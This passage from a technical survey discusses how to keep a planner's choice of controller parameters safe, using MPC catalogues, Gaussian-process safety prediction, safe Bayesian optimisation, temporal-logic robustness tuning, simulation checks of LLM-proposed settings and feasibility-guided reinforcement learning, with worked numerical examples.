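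A learned policy picks one of the 26 entries every 1.6 seconds, using the car's speed, its recent errors and the next three seconds of the planned route. After training, it used entries tuned for straights on straights and entries tuned for curves on curves. It balanced the two errors better than any single entry did, even on a track that neither the search nor the training had used.

Zarrouki and colleagues claim that even an untrained policy guarantees safe driving, because every entry it can choose from the catalogue is safe. In simulation, an untrained policy drove about as accurately as an MPC hand-tuned by an expert. But each entry had passed its trials as a constant setting, and switching between settings that are each stable can make a system unstable. A 110-second test drive has time for at most 68 switches, while the 26 entries allow 650 different ones, and the untrained policy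 used only part of the catalogue. The team gives no stability analysis of the switching, so the drives are encouraging but don't guarantee safety.

Switching may do less harm here than it would with gains, because the MPC replans from the car's actual state after every change. However, the two penalties in each entry determine how firmly the MPC keeps to its soft limits. The catalogue is short enough to test more thoroughly. An engineer could simulate all 650 changes at several points on the track, and could also use Branicky's check, which needs a finite list of settings, if each entry has a known Lyapunov function.

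The approval also depends on the MPC's internal model of the car. The team notes that changing this model also requires adjusting the weights, so the designer would have to rebuild the catalogue.

### Predicting safety from earlier trials

A catalogue excludes every untested setting, even those that differ only slightly from a tested one. A Gaussian process can estimate whether such settings are safe. This statistical model gives a best guess μ and a standard deviation σ for the result at any setting. Near a tested setting, the guess is close to the measured result and σ is small. Further away, the guess returns to the value assumed before any tests and σ grows.

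Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, used this to restrict a learner that adjusts an MPC's parameters. After each run, the program records z, the largest amount by which the robot exceeded a limit. A negative z means that the robot stayed within the limit with room to spare. The learner may move to a new setting only if

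μ + cσ ≤ 0,

where c depends on the required probability of safety and is 1.28 for 90%.

Suppose the starting guess is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and one precisely measured run gave z = −1. The model also needs a length scale, the distance between settings over which results stay similar. With the same formula for similarity that Airaldi and colleagues use, the predictions are:

| Distance from the tested setting (length scales) | Best guess for z | Standard deviation | Estimated probability of safety |
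|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | −0.88 | 0.47 | 97% |
| 1 | −0.61 | 0.80 | 78% |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.99 | 55% |
| 3 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 50% |

The 90% rule therefore accepts settings up to about 0.7 length scales away. The 50% in the last row comes from the starting guess and contains almost no information about the robot. The other rows are reliable only if the length scale is right. A resonance much narrower than the length scale could lie between two tested settings that both look safe.

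Airaldi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter flying to a target in wind. The MPC's model of the drone started with errors of about 20%, and the learner could adjust three parameters: the strength of gravity, the vertical thrust and an extra safety margin on the limits. They tested two versions of the safety rule, one starting with no data and the other with five results from earlier simulations. Over 50 flights, repeated in 100 simulations, these reduced the number of flights that broke a limit by 57% and 64%.

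The remaining unsafe flights are partly due to how the method starts. If the first flight breaks a limit, the best guess for z is positive everywhere, so no setting has even a 50% estimated chance of respecting that limit. The program then lowers the required probability until some setting passes. In the version without earlier data, the required probability had to fall well below 90% at first, so protection was weakest when the program had the least flight data. Airaldi and colleagues suggest starting from a setting already known to be safe, which the program could fall back on.

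The 90% also applies to each limit separately. If a task has six limits and the risks are independent, a setting that barely meets the rule for each has a 53% chance of staying within all six. The method also assumes that the result depends only on the setting, so every run has to start and end in the same conditions. If a planner calls a skill from many states, the model also needs the state as an input, which requires many more trials.

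Safe Bayesian optimisation uses a similar model to decide which setting to try next. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause tuned a real quadcopter with SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from a safe but poor controller and tries a new setting only if performance is very likely to stay above a safe threshold. The safety guarantee requires an upper bound on a "norm", a number that describes how sharply performance can vary with the parameters. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls this requirement a severe limitation and cites experiments in which an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues estimated the norm from data, with statistical guarantees, and tested their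 algorithm on a real inverted pendulum. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) avoids the norm by limiting how steeply the safety margin can change. If a tested gain leaves a margin of 0.3 and the margin changes by at most 0.1 per unit of gain, every gain within 3 units is safe. Engineers can interpret this limit more easily than a norm, but the guarantee still depends on the limit being correct.

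### Searching for a setting that meets a written requirement

A pass or fail result does not show whether a search is getting closer to a safe setting. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay below 1 m" or "settle within 15 seconds", solves this by giving each simulated motion a robustness score. The score is positive if the motion meets the requirement and negative if it does not, and its size is the margin by which the motion meets or misses the requirement. For "x stays below 1", the score is the smallest value of 1 − x during the motion. If a motion must meet several requirements, its score is the lowest of the individual scores.

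Take the tool from the previous section, which passes 0.8 m at 1 m/s on its way towards a wall at 1 m. Suppose it must never reach the wall and must come to rest beyond 0.82 m:

| Setpoint (m) | Score for avoiding the wall | Score for resting beyond 0.82 m | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.016 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 0.84 | +0.005 | +0.020 | +0.005 |
| 0.95 | −0.034 | +0.130 | −0.034 |

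Only the middle setpoint meets both requirements. The score also shows how large the simulation error can be before a setpoint may become unsafe. If the real tool always stays within 5 mm of the simulated motion, a setpoint of 0.84 m is safe, but with a larger error the tool could hit the wall.

In 2010, Alexandre Donzé described Breach, a toolbox that calculates such scores and searches for parameters. Singh and Saha built a tuning program on it in *Specification Guided Automated Synthesis of Feedback Controllers* (2021). Breach first looks for a simulated run with the lowest possible score. If that score is negative, the program finds which gain contributed most to the controller's output while the requirement was failing. It tries this gain at half and at one and a half times its value, continues in the better direction, and repeats the process until the score is positive.

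In one example, a quadcopter had to come within 0.1 of its target height in 15 seconds and stay there. With gains of kp = 5, ki = 1 and kd = 10, the score was −0.031. The program selected kp as the gain to change, and raising it to 7.5 gave a score of +0.029. When the same controller also had to meet requirements on overshoot and response speed, kp had to rise to about 38.

Singh and Saha tried the program on eleven control systems, and it met every requirement at once on four of them. It may have failed on others partly because it changes one gain at a time. For an aircraft's pitch controller, it met four of the five requirements, while simulated annealing, a random search that can change all the gains together, met all five. But simulated annealing did no better on the other ten systems.

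When the program cannot meet every requirement, it keeps the best gains it has found and loosens the requirements that failed. For a robot arm with two closely linked PID controllers, it raised the permitted peak from 2.3 to 2.53 times the target angle. This may be acceptable if the limit was a preference, but not if it marks the position of a wall, so a designer has to state which requirements the program may loosen.

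A positive score does not prove that a setting is safe. Singh and Saha acknowledge that Breach's search can miss a run that breaks the requirement, and that their program guarantees a correct controller only if the search never misses such a run. The program also returns only one setting, but a planner needs several to choose from. The designer could score many settings and catalogue those with comfortable margins.

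### Checking each proposal in simulation

A planner does not need to know the whole admissible set if a simulator can test each setting it proposes. This approach suits language models, which propose settings slowly enough to leave time to simulate each one.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, describe such a check for machines that run thin film over a series of rollers. The film wrinkles or tears if its tension varies too much. A language model looks at how the machine is performing and suggests new controller parameters. The program simulates the complete new setting and approves it only if three conditions hold:

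- The motor torques and their rates of change stay within limits.
- A combined measure of tracking error, overshoot and settling time improves.
- The worst error stays below a tolerance when the simulated machine's properties vary within a chosen range.

The language model's changes reduced the average tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons in one test and from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons in the other. The controller became more accurate, but these figures don't measure how well the check protects the machine. Li and colleagues do not report how many proposals the check rejected or what those proposals would have done. The "real" machine was also a simulation, and the team leaves hardware tests to future work.

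The team deliberately made the checking model inaccurate, with a third less friction than the simulated machine and disturbances a fifth as strong. The first controller the language model chose had an average error of 0.38 newtons in the checking model but 2.36 newtons on the simulated machine, where the motor commands also oscillated. Later changes corrected this, but a machine with less tolerance for error might have torn the film before the first correction.

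The third condition protects against such differences only if the chosen range includes the real machine's values. In the PID example, one pair of gains was stable with friction of 0.2 but unstable with 0.1. That pair would pass a check that varied the friction by only 10% around 0.2.

Requiring performance to improve can also block a safe choice. If someone walks up to a machine, the right setting may be slower and have a larger tracking error, so this check would reject it. For a planner whose goals change, it would be better to judge safety separately from performance.

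### When some conditions cannot be made safe

All these methods look for a safe setting, but sometimes none exists. For the tool at 0.8 m moving at 2 m/s, every permitted setpoint leads to a collision. A simulator can show that a particular attempt failed, but not whether a better controller would have succeeded.

In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for learned policies. Their "parameters" are conditions the policy has to cope with, such as the starting speed or how slippery the road is, rather than settings a planner chooses. If the policy trains on randomly drawn conditions, it gets little practice with rare ones that are difficult but possible to handle safely. If it always trains on the worst condition, it may learn nothing, because every policy fails in some conditions, such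 as driving too fast on ice.

Feasibility-Guided Exploration learns which conditions can be made safe as it trains the policy. In a simulator without randomness, one safe run shows that a condition can be made safe, but a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. The method therefore keeps a list of every condition that any version of the policy has handled safely. It trains a classifier on a mixture of examples from this list and results from the current policy.

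Suppose 90% of the examples come from the list, and a condition is equally common in both sources. If the policy once handled this condition but now always fails, an ideal classifier still gives it a score of 90%. An impossible condition is never on the list and never produces a safe run, so its score is 0%. The policy then gets extra training on conditions that the classifier scores as impossible, in case the classifier is wrong, and on conditions that the policy used to handle but now handles badly.

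In one simulated task, a hopping robot had to avoid falling into a small gap between two platforms. Once the policy could handle the flat ground, the method devoted about a third of its practice to the gap and eventually solved it. Across all the tasks, which also included flying an aircraft and driving, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of difficult conditions than the best existing method.

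A planner could use such a classifier to decide when not to start a skill. An ideal classifier is guaranteed never to label an impossible condition as possible, but a trained neural network only approximates one. The method also assumes no randomness, and So and colleagues acknowledge both this and that they have not proved that training converges. A real robot's behavior can vary between runs, so one safe run may have been luck.

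### Where the data stop

Trials give confidence only about settings and conditions like those tested, and a planner may choose others. Suppose an engineer measures the mobile robot's stopping distance by changing one parameter at a time. The robot needs 0.45 m at the default settings. Raising the speed to 2 m/s adds 0.95 m, and raising the replanning interval to 1 second adds 0.8 m. A model that adds these effects predicts 2.2 m for both changes together, but the robot needs 3 m. With 2.5 m clear, the setting would pass a check based on this model, and the robot would hit the obstacle.

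A planner rewarded for high speeds and long intervals will choose this setting, even if the model is right about nearly all the others. A Gaussian process would help because its uncertainty is high far from the tested settings, but not if its length scale is too long.

A catalogue or a simulation check keeps the planner from using untested settings, but a tested setting may still be unsafe in new conditions. A catalogue entry that passed on a dry track may fail on a wet one. A simulator fitted to data from slow operation may be inaccurate at high speed, so checks that rely on it may be wrong there too.

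The designer can reduce the problem by testing the settings the planner chooses. In the stopping example, a single careful trial at 2 m/s with a 1-second interval would reveal the error. After the designer corrects the model, the planner may find another setting that the model wrongly accepts. The designer therefore has to repeat the testing and correction until the planner's choices pass, and start again whenever the planner's objective changes.
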